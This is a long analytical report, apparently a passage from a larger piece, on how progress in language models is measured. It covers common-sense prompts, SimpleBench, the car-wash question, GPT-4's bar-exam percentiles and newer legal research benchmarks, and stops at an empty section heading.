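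Alexander also thought some of the failures came from the form of the prompt. The model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as an error. But Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English, so another language is a likely continuation in ordinary text. When Alexander asked directly for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model's answer was English. A rise in scores between GPT-2 and later models may therefore partly reflect training the later models to treat a prompt as a question.

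The selection of prompts was a more serious problem. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, someone who reruns only a model's failures can find improvement but not deterioration. The frogs prompt could not have been in Alexander's sample, because GPT-3 had got it right. Even an unchanged model would seem to improve. If a model answered every prompt correctly 45% of the time, purely at random, and a tester reran six of its failures, the model would get 2.7 of them right on average, and four or more right about one time in four.

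This assumption is extreme, since some of the original failures were probably consistent. But Davis and Marcus's rerun included the same six prompts, and they recorded three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. They and Alexander used much the same model, so random variation and stricter grading account for the lower score.

The two sides disagreed less about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggested. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought they still lacked a model of the world, and his evidence was how easy it was to find new failures. Many people had recently been impressed by how much the instruction "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's answers, but Davis made it fail on his first attempt by asking when a dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months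 at the earliest, on the grounds that burying the cow would take a few hours and a new cow would take nine months to be born.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In a second reply on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that a high error rate doesn't establish that an ability is absent. He had put Marcus' questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. The child was presumably using the same mental processes as an adult, only less well.

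The two positions imply different changes in scores. If models lack something essential, they should improve on published examples but keep failing on new ones of the same kind. If the shortfall is one of degree, they should fail less often on the new examples too. Rerunning a fixed set of published prompts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### GPT-4 and the 15 prompts

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all 15 prompts from *My Bet* and told it to keep its answers under 50 words. It got all 15 right. A model that was right 45% of the time would do that about six times in a million attempts, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. But a model that was right 82% of the time would do it about once in 20 attempts, so GPT-4 could still fail on a fair number of other prompts.

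The obvious objection was that the prompts had contaminated GPT-4's training data. They had been on the web for years, and OpenAI's staff knew about them, so the company might even have trained GPT-4 on the right answers. Defenders of the result replied that the web pages mostly contained GPT-3's mistakes, which were unlikely to teach a model to avoid them. But Alexander's post and the 2022 rerun also printed many correct continuations and marked them as correct.

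Changing the prompts was a better way to check for memorisation. In 2022, Alexander had tried a similar example alongside each original and found no sign that OpenAI had simply added Marcus' examples. The reader who tested GPT-4 altered a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. This is weak evidence on its own, but together with the scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement. GPT-4 still failed at some simple tasks. For example, it gave "third" as the third word of "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence".

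### SimpleBench, from 25% to 87%

Later testers needed questions that new models hadn't seen and that still gave them trouble. Philip, who makes the YouTube channel AI Explained, began publishing such a test, *Simple Bench*, in 2024. Its questions describe everyday scenes in words and often contain a distraction, such as a string of numbers that seem to require a calculation when the situation makes it irrelevant. Philip stated on an early version of the site that the questions were entirely private, to prevent contamination.

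The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each model answers every question five times, and the reported score is the average. The standard prompt is to reason step by step and choose the most realistic answer. Random guessing would score about 17%.

The table's figures up to late 2025 come mostly from the SimpleBench leaderboard. The most recent ones come from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September 2026 in *SimpleBench* (2026), a review page by the browser company Tabbit.

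| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo 25.1%, o1-preview 41.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) 41.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro 27.1% |
| First half of 2025 | o3 (high) 53.1% | Claude Opus 4 58.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) 62.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | GPT-5 (high) 56.7%, GPT-5 Pro 61.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 62.0% | Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro 74.1% | Claude Fable 5 81.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.6% |
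| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 86.6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4% |

Google held the lead for some months. Claude Fable 5 took it by 2.3 points in June 2026, as Mikhail Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter on AI leaderboards. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro are a tenth of a point apart, which is effectively level because it amounts to about one of the 1,065 answers each model gives.

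Which of these gains looks larger depends on the measure. OpenAI's score rose 32 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 and 27 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but errors fell 42% in the first step and 62% in the second. The odds of a right answer rose 3.9-fold both times. However, the questions have only six options, so many of GPT-4 Turbo's right answers must have been lucky guesses. If the scores are adjusted so that pure guessing counts as zero, the odds rose about eightfold in the first step and a little over fourfold in the second. Both gains were large on all of these measures.

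Some published tables rescale scores so that random guessing earns 0%. On that scale Gemini 3 Pro scores 71.7% instead of 76.4%, so comparing models across the two kinds of table could show a false gain or loss of several points.

Reasoning training contributed to the gains on the leaderboard, but broad everyday knowledge seems to matter at least as much. The small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored only 18.1% and 22.8%, no better than many ordinary models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, almost matched o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without extended reasoning, and turning it on raised the score only from 44.9% to 46.4%. The standard prompt already asks ordinary models to work step by step, which probably reduces the difference. Developers publish too little about their models to settle how much reasoning and knowledge each contribute.

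### Did GPT-5.2 get worse?

One result seems to contradict the upward trend. In December 2025, the AI news site Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 45.8%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-5 Pro, which would be a drop of about 16 points in four months.

But GPT-5 Pro is a more expensive version that uses more computing on each question. At the "high" effort setting, GPT-5 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 scored 7.4 points below GPT-5.1, which would probably be a real decline if it also ran at high effort, but Aigazine didn't give the setting.

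The Pro versions are easier to compare. Their scores rose fairly steadily, from 61.6% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-5.4 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with no sign of a large, lasting loss of common sense in OpenAI's models. Even so, GPT-5.2 may have been worse than GPT-5 on these questions, since OpenAI designed it largely for spreadsheets and long documents. GPT-4o had shown a similar pattern earlier, scoring 17.8%, roughly the level of guessing, against 25.1% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The SimpleBench team suspected that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for coding and mathematics at the expense of more general reasoning.

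### Are models now better than people?

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. In mid-2026, every model listed on the SimpleBench site was still below it, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. By September, two models had passed the baseline and GPT-6 Astra was 0.1 percentage points below it.

Only nine people took the human test. According to Tabbit, all were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for human accuracy would run from about 79% to 89%.

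The nine people's answers weren't independent, because how careful a person is affects how they do on all 25 questions. If their scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the interval for their average would widen to between 76% and 91%. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is much too small to show that it does better than people like these, let alone people in general.

The comparison also depends on which people take the test. In 2024, Philip wrote that English speakers, including bright high-school students, could score more than 90%. The best models still score below that. Both figures could be right, because one is an average and the other is what attentive people can achieve. A business that wants to know whether a model will misread situations more often than its staff do would need to test its own staff on the same questions.

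The models' scores are more precise, but they also depend on one person. According to the newsletter Signal to Noise, Philip runs the tests and posts new results first on the LM Council website. Having one person run the tests keeps the method consistent and the questions mostly private. But because new results appear elsewhere first, the main site can lag behind, and claims based on it that people still lead may be out of date.

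### Walking to the car wash

Early in 2026, a question that most people consider trivial spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash. Many models recommended walking, on the grounds that the distance was short and walking would save fuel.

Felix Wunderlich, of the software company Opper, asked 53 models the question once each for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and 11 answered correctly. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and, more surprisingly, the small and old Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were wrong every time.

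A single answer was a poor measure of a model's reliability. Perplexity's model Sonar answered the question correctly in the first round, then incorrectly ten times in a row. In every run it gave much the same long argument that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution, but it reached a different conclusion after the first round. A grader who looked only at the choice would have credited Sonar with common sense in that round.

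The results also varied sharply between releases from the same company:

| Model | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |

OpenAI's results resemble those from the frogs prompt, with the newer GPT-5.1 failing where GPT-5 had mostly succeeded. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the two models had been equally good, the probability of all seven successes coming from GPT-5 would have been only about 1 in 650.

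The settings offer a better explanation. Wunderlich used each company's default settings for developers. OpenAI's default was a medium amount of reasoning for GPT-5 but none for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the newer models probably answered with no reasoning beyond the short explanation the test required. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay likewise says that failures typically come from smaller models or from ones with their thinking mode switched off. The drop therefore matters to anyone who used the defaults, but it isn't good evidence that the underlying model had got worse.

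Wunderlich also had the company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. 71.5% chose to drive, fewer than he had expected, and he remarked that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because GPT-5's comes from one model giving different answers to the same question, while the human score comes from different people answering once each. Someone who understood the question would probably answer correctly all ten times. GPT-5's ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

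People taking an online survey may also have skimmed the question, or assumed that the car was already at the car wash. Even so, if more than a quarter of people get such an easy question wrong, a model's mistake on it doesn't show that the model lacks an ability every human has. The survey result also illustrates how low a human baseline can fall when respondents have little reason to concentrate.

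### New wordings and real scenes

The car-wash question is now almost useless for testing new models, because its answer is widely available online. The 100-foot version that IBM discusses has the same answer, so a new test should have the opposite one. For example, if the car is already at the car wash and its owner is at home with a second car, the owner should walk, because driving would leave both cars there.

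Google has built a benchmark around this kind of variation. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. The benchmark tests whether a model can answer everyday questions and slight variations of them correctly every time. Google reports that the leading models made significant progress over six months. It is also inviting the public to submit questions that current models get wrong, which is close to the test Marcus proposed in 2022 but with many more people looking for failures.

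Images remain much harder than text. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, has 288 questions about still scenes and 234 about video clips. One asks whether a car will fit between two parked vehicles, and another asks who in a room has the unspoken authority. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models tested, with 53.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while the median was 30.9%.

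The researchers examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% of them to visual errors and only 5% to faulty logic. Typically, the model missed a detail that a person would have used, such as a glance or the width of a gap. Letting the models write out more reasoning, about 4,000 tokens per answer on average, didn't solve the problem and sometimes lowered the score. Cropping the images to the relevant part barely helped either.

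GPT-6 Astra does about as well as nine ordinary people on SimpleBench, where the questions already describe the relevant details in words. But it is almost 40 points behind people when it has to find the details in a picture or video itself.

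## How large was the gain on the bar exam from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. This rise of about 80 percentile points is probably the most widely repeated measure of progress between two generations of language models. GPT-4's answers were much better than GPT-3.5's, but the size of the rise also depends on which test-takers the models are compared with.

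### The exam and its percentiles

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts 12 hours over two days and has a maximum score of 400.

| Part | Content | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

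A typical MBE question describes an invented dispute and offers four answers. In one sample, a train has hit a man's car, and a neighbour who wasn't there offers to testify that the train always sounds its whistle at that crossing. The candidate has to know that a court can admit this testimony as evidence of a routine practice. In the drafting tasks, candidates get a client's file and a small library of law from an imaginary state, which they must rely on even where it contradicts real law.

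Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and a score of 270 passes in most states that use the exam. The parts generally have no separate minimums, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays. Examiners convert the number of correct MBE answers to a scaled score, and about 60% correct gives roughly 133 points out of 200. They then scale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the MBE scores.

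Someone at the 90th percentile scored higher than about 90% of the group, so the same score can have a much higher percentile in a weak group than in a strong one.

### GPT-3.5's attempt in December 2022

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 release, a practice MBE from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real exam. They tried seven kinds of prompt. Some asked for a single answer, with or without an explanation, and others asked for a best answer and a backup. The most successful prompt asked the model to rank its top three choices, and they used it in 41 of the 107 sample exams they ran. Training the model further on 200 practice questions lowered its score.

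With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the questions right. Guessing would give 25%, and the average student gets 68%. The model almost matched students on evidence (63% against 65%) but got about half as many right on criminal law (35% against 71%).

GPT-3.5 ranked the right answer among its first two choices 71% of the time and among its first three 88% of the time. Random ranking would give 50% and 75%, and Bommarito and Katz took the difference as a sign that the model often had the relevant legal knowledge but answered wrongly because of confusing wording. However, its first choice alone was right half the time, so picking the second and third choices at random would still have given 67% and 83%. The actual figures are only four and five points higher, which is fairly weak evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge when its first choice was wrong.

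Bommarito and Katz wrote that it was "quite possible" that a model would pass the MBE within 18 months. They didn't base this only on past scores, since they also mentioned anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. GPT-4 passed less than three months later. It passed the written parts as well, which the forecast hadn't covered. In Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, Katz recalled that many people had expected AI to pass the multiple-choice part eventually but never the essays. (One early success doesn't establish how well anyone can forecast such scores in general.)

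### GPT-4's scores

OpenAI gave Katz, Bommarito and colleagues early access to GPT-4. Their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), compared it with earlier models, including a test version of ChatGPT that ran another GPT-3.5 release.

| Part | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MBE questions right | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| MBE points out of 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Average essay mark out of 6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
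| Average drafting mark out of 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Total out of 400 | 213 | 297 |

On the MBE, the score rose 26.5 percentage points, errors fell 52% and the odds of a right answer rose 3.2-fold. Text-davinci-003, the model from the December test, scored lower this time, at 45.1%, partly because Katz and colleagues used a newer practice exam and partly because they averaged over all their prompts instead of reporting the best. Subtracting December's best result from GPT-4's average would understate the gain from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 by about five points.

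The improvement varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 88.1% on contracts, but only from 67.8% to 79.7% on real property. GPT-4 still scored below the average student on torts and constitutional law.

GPT-4's essays mostly stated the relevant rules more completely than ChatGPT's and kept to the question. One question was whether a court should admit an expert's testimony, which depends on four requirements in the federal rules of evidence. GPT-4 covered all four, while ChatGPT missed one and discussed an irrelevant rule. GPT-4 also made mistakes, for example in dividing the assets of an invalid trust.

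A law professor and a practising lawyer, both among the study's four authors, graded the written answers. They compared each answer with good answers by real candidates that state bars had published, and peers who reviewed samples gave marks at least as high. The researchers split the written questions into parts and submitted them one at a time, which produced more detailed answers. Two of the authors worked for Casetext, a company that was launching a tool for lawyers based on GPT-4, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

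The percentiles were a minor part of the study. In a footnote to their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that an online chart from a recent exam would put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 close to the 90th. OpenAI's website and technical report gave the "top 10%" figure without a source. Later accounts were even less precise. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release, paired the 90th percentile with a score of "75 percent on the bar exam", but 75% was the score on the multiple-choice part alone. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam*, an online leaderboard, lists GPT-4's score as 90.0%, as if the percentile were the share of questions it got right.

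### Which test-takers did GPT-4 beat?

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. The National Conference of Bar Examiners doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. The best-known unofficial figures come from Illinois, which published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, which matches the headline figure.

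But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The February chart therefore compares GPT-4 largely with people who had recently failed.

Martínez next used the Illinois chart for July, which put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, so he also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers alone. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve, took the average (287.6) from national MBE data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate. Finally, he removed everyone scoring below 270 to approximate the people who become lawyers.

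| Comparison group | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, MBE | GPT-4, written parts | GPT-3.5, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0 |

(Martínez also gives the 48th percentile among those who passed, but his own conversion table assigns that to a score of 300. GPT-4 scored 297 or 298, so the 45th fits better.)

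Martínez told the New York State Bar Association for its article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that first-time test takers seemed the fairest comparison unless the percentile was meant to show where GPT-4 stood among lawyers. First-timers are probably the better group for most purposes, because nobody yet knows which of them will pass. Even then, candidates gain little by scoring well above the pass mark, so their scores don't show the best they could do.

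The average MBE score was still lower in February than in July in 2026. The national average in July was 140.7, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall, Portending Declines in July 2026 Bar Exam Pass* (2026). State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2026 Bar Exam Results* (2026) gives a national average for February of 1312 on California's scale, or about 131 on the usual one. A model with the same score in both months would therefore still rank higher in February.

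### Why the same gain produces different percentiles

GPT-4's total was 84 points higher than GPT-3.5's. The headline figure for this gain was 80 percentile points, but the rise was 67 percentile points among July test-takers, 60 among first-timers and 45 among those who passed. The percentile gain also depends on the starting score. In the smaller example here, based on Martínez's conversion table, each row is a gain of 20 exam points, and the other columns give the resulting rise in percentile points.

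| Change in total score | February | July | First-timers | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 to 240 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 280 to 300 | 17 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| 340 to 360 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 5 | 7 |

A candidate's percentile rises fastest where many people have similar scores. Improving from 280 to 300 moves a candidate ahead of a third of those who passed, while the same 20-point gain from 220 to 240 moves a candidate ahead of none of them. GPT-3.5 scored below nearly everyone and GPT-4 scored above the middle range where many scores fall, so the percentile gain would be large against almost any comparison group.

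The same problem affects comparisons between exams. Martínez notes that the headline gain on the bar exam was far larger than GPT-4's gain on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which he puts at 40 percentile points, or its 36-point gain on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. A model that starts at the 60th percentile can't rise by more than 40 points, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 improved more at law than at reading. If the comparison group for the bar exam is first-time test-takers, the difference between the bar exam and LSAT gains shrinks from 40 percentile points to 20.

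The writing results are harder to explain. GPT-4 stayed at about GPT-3.5's percentile on the GRE's writing test, the 54th, and its percentile didn't improve on two school English exams either. On the bar exam's written parts, it rose from the bottom to the 42nd percentile among first-time test takers. Martínez sees this contrast as a reason to doubt the bar essay marks. But bar essays also reward knowledge of legal rules, which the MBE results suggest had improved a great deal, so a larger gain there isn't implausible.

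### Checking the scores themselves

Martínez also ran GPT-4 through the multiple-choice test 50 times, using two prompts and five temperature settings. It averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference.

More extreme changes to the prompt did affect accuracy. It fell to 70.9% when Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" and rose to 79.5% when he added worked examples and used the best settings. The scaled scores were about 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test-takers. Changing the prompt therefore moved the same model by 23 percentile points, more than half of the gain he cites on the LSAT from one generation to the next.

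He identified three ways in which the grading differed from a real exam's, though he didn't regrade the essays. Official graders use a detailed rubric for each question, train for the work, and first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, so that they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and no such training, and their main graders knew which answers came from a model. The published answers they used as a guide came from people who had passed, but nobody had said what marks those answers received. Small errors would matter, because a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile among first-timers to the 24th.

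The points for the written parts also match a proportional conversion of the raw marks. GPT-4 scored 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, and 70% of the 200 points available is 140. Real examiners would have scaled the marks against those of other candidates, which could have raised or lowered the score.

GPT-4 would probably have passed even so. Its total would fall below 270 only if the graders had overstated its written score by more than 27 points, nearly two-thirds of its lead over ChatGPT on those parts. Katz similarly said that the multiple-choice score left a lot of room for error elsewhere. The claim that GPT-4 passed is therefore much more secure than any claim about its percentile.

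Katz and colleagues don't seem to have published a separate reply, although Martínez thanks Katz for comments. The final version of their article, from April 2024, lists his paper in its references and indirectly responds to some of the criticism. In it, they acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official grading process, and add that they debated each mark and tried to be conservative. They also changed their description of the samples sent to peers from "blinded" in the draft to "selected". They kept the scores and the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed.

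### Bar and law-school exams in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, general-purpose models had little room left to improve on the MBE. The legal-software company Descrybe tested three of them on the examiners' 200-question practice exam, apparently the one Katz and colleagues used. According to LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 93.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe's own product scored 100%. The company had an interest in the result, but it published its method and invited others to repeat the test.

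The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 looks smaller or larger than the one before it, depending on the measure:

| MBE comparison | Percentage-point gain | Fall in errors | Odds multiplied by | Rise in percentile among first-timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to GPT-4 | 26.5 | 52% | 3.2 | 73 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 73% | 4.6 | about 20 |

The last figure is based on converting 93.5% to a scaled score of about 185, an extrapolation from Martínez's results. GPT-4 had already outscored most test-takers, so even a perfect successor could have gained only about 20 percentile points. The second step also took almost three years, and the two teams used different prompts. Contamination is a greater worry for the newer model. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for the questions and found none, but the practice exam has been on sale since 2021.

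The exam no longer separates the best models well. GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by three questions, which could easily be chance, and Claude Opus 4.5 by ten, which is only just enough to suggest a real difference. *Thomson* (2026), on the further training of frontier models, still includes 608 MBE questions among its tests. Tests of legal tasks outside exams can have the same problem. The top nine models on LegalBench were within 1.6 points of one another in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026).

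*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) also reports the first documented case of a language model answering every question on an official LSAT correctly. For the eight reasoning models tested, changing the prompt or shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference. Removing the reasoning that models write out before answering lowered the best models' accuracy by up to eight percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning questions. Small models trained to imitate larger ones wrote out similar reasoning but scored far lower, so the LSAT can still distinguish weak models from strong ones. Because the test had already been published, models may have recalled the text of the right answers, which shuffling the options wouldn't prevent.

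Professors at the University of Maryland have given OpenAI's models their own final exams, which require written answers, and graded them on the same curve as their students. GPT-4's grades in 2023 ranged from C− to B. In 2025, the reasoning model o3 got grades from B to A+. In 2026, GPT-5.5, with its reasoning effort set to "xhigh", got grades from B+ to A+ on eight exams, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

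The professors suggest that progress may have plateaued, and that GPT-5.5 may even have done slightly worse. They attribute o3's second-lowest grade to human error. Its lowest was in administrative law, where the Supreme Court had overruled a central precedent after o3's training data ended. But the professors acknowledge that eight exams are too few to establish a plateau. Letter grades can also fail to show improvement at the top, because the best answer in the class gets the same grade however far ahead it is.

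Question format still matters a great deal outside the United States. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) presents the first language-model system to pass that exam in its original question format, in which each question combines several legal propositions. Systems that judged the propositions separately did worse. The new system uses a specially trained model that checks its own answers. The researchers haven't yet tried the essay part.

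*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares multiple-choice and written exams in India. On three multiple-choice exams for law graduates and judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores by an average of 14 to 25 marks. On three written papers from an exam for advocates, all five graders gave human answers a higher total than Gemini's. The human lead ranged from 9 to 50 marks depending on the grader, so a later model could appear to close most of the gap only because a different grader marked its answers.

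Another way to make an exam harder is to offer more wrong answers. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, includes multiple-choice questions with 16 options as well as questions with the usual four. Guessing would score about 6% with 16 options, compared with 25% with four. The researchers have used the 16-option version to test newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

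## How much better have models become at legal research and drafting?

Exams such as the bar consist mostly of short questions about tidy sets of facts, while clients pay lawyers for longer work, such as researching how courts have treated a clause or drafting one. Language models improved quickly at this work during 2026, but they still seldom finish it without an error. On one test of realistic assignments, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement 8.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, did so 15.0% of the time.

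### Scoring work that has no answer key

Grading a legal memo takes judgement, unlike grading a multiple-choice question, because good lawyers would write different memos about the same deal. Experts can give each memo an overall mark, as graders did for GPT-4's bar essays, but such marks vary between graders. Most recent tests instead use a rubric, a list of requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. Graders are more likely to agree on whether a memo gives the date a licence expires than on whether the memo is thorough.

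Lawyers still disagree fairly often when they grade answers with rubrics. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three lawyers to grade 45 model-written answers against a total of 341 rubric requirements. Pairs of lawyers agreed on 83.4% of the requirements. GPT-5.4 agreed with the lawyers' majority verdict on 87.4%, and the researchers then used it to grade everything else, because there were thousands of long answers, too many for a panel of lawyers to read.

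A rubric can produce two very different scores. The share of requirements met gives partial credit, while the all-pass score counts only answers that meet every requirement. By the formula for tasks with many steps, a model that met each of 30 requirements 95% of the time would meet all of them only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

That formula assumes independent misses, but real misses cluster in the hardest assignments. One miss can also cause others. A model that overlooks a contract will not mention it, state how much money is at stake, or say what the client should do about it. Both effects make the true all-pass score higher than the formula suggests.

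Grader mistakes, by contrast, can make all-pass scores too low. If a grader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each requirement that an answer met, a perfect answer with 60 requirements would get full marks only 55% of the time. The highest achievable all-pass score may therefore be well below 100%.

A rubric lists what an answer should contain, so it can miss things that shouldn't be there. A memo might meet every requirement and still cite a case that doesn't exist. Testers therefore check separately for invented claims, often called hallucinations. Some fail any answer with citations they can't verify, while others count the claims that the client's documents don't support.

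### LegalBench and BigLaw Bench

Earlier tests used much shorter tasks. LegalBench, which legal scholars and computer scientists built in 2023, is a large collection of legal reasoning questions. Scores on it now barely rise from one release to the next. In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed GPT-5 at 86.0%, GPT-5.5 at 86.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.0%.

Models with similar scores on LegalBench can differ widely in research ability. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.7% and Grok 4.7 scored 84.4%, but on Vals AI's newer test of open-ended legal research, Kimi got 16% of questions fully right and Grok got 47%.

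In 2024, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, published BigLaw Bench, a set of tasks based on work that lawyers bill to clients. By April 2026, models had little room left to improve on it either. GPT-5.4 scored 91.0% and GPT-5.5 91.7% (Morano, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Launches With 91.7% Benchmark Score*).

Harvey then added a set of hard research problems in US case law. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, it chose problems that leading models couldn't solve, even with web search. This gives new models plenty of room to improve, but it also exaggerates their progress, just as rerunning only GPT-3's failures did.

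Two benchmarks from 2026 have largely replaced these tests. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark covers drafting from a client's documents, and Vals AI's Legal Research Bench covers finding and applying the law.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. It has 1,250 assignments in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 requirements, or about 60 per assignment (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). *RRSI* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own scaffolding, reports that each assignment has between 20 and 100 requirements. Each assignment comes with a folder of documents and an instruction of about fifty words, like a request from a law firm partner to a junior colleague.

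In one assignment, a client plans to buy a fictional software company, Crestview, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts change or end if the company is sold. The model gets a folder with eight important contracts and other papers that may not matter. It has to find the contracts that a sale would affect, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

The rubric for this memo has 57 requirements covering nine legal problems that the test's designers planted in the documents. One requirement is to notice that a licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Harder ones include adding up the client's total financial exposure and reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently. Each problem accounts for between four and nine requirements, so a model that misses one problem can fail several requirements.

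Grupen and colleagues argue for all-pass scoring. They say a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal or become a problem after it closes. That reasoning fits work that goes straight to a client. But a lawyer who plans to check the draft anyway may find a memo that meets 55 of the 57 requirements very useful, and for that lawyer the partial-credit score is more informative.

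Leading models completed fewer than 10% of the assignments in Harvey's first published results, as Baruo (2026) reported in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*.

### Scores up to GPT-6.2 Astra and Astra for Law

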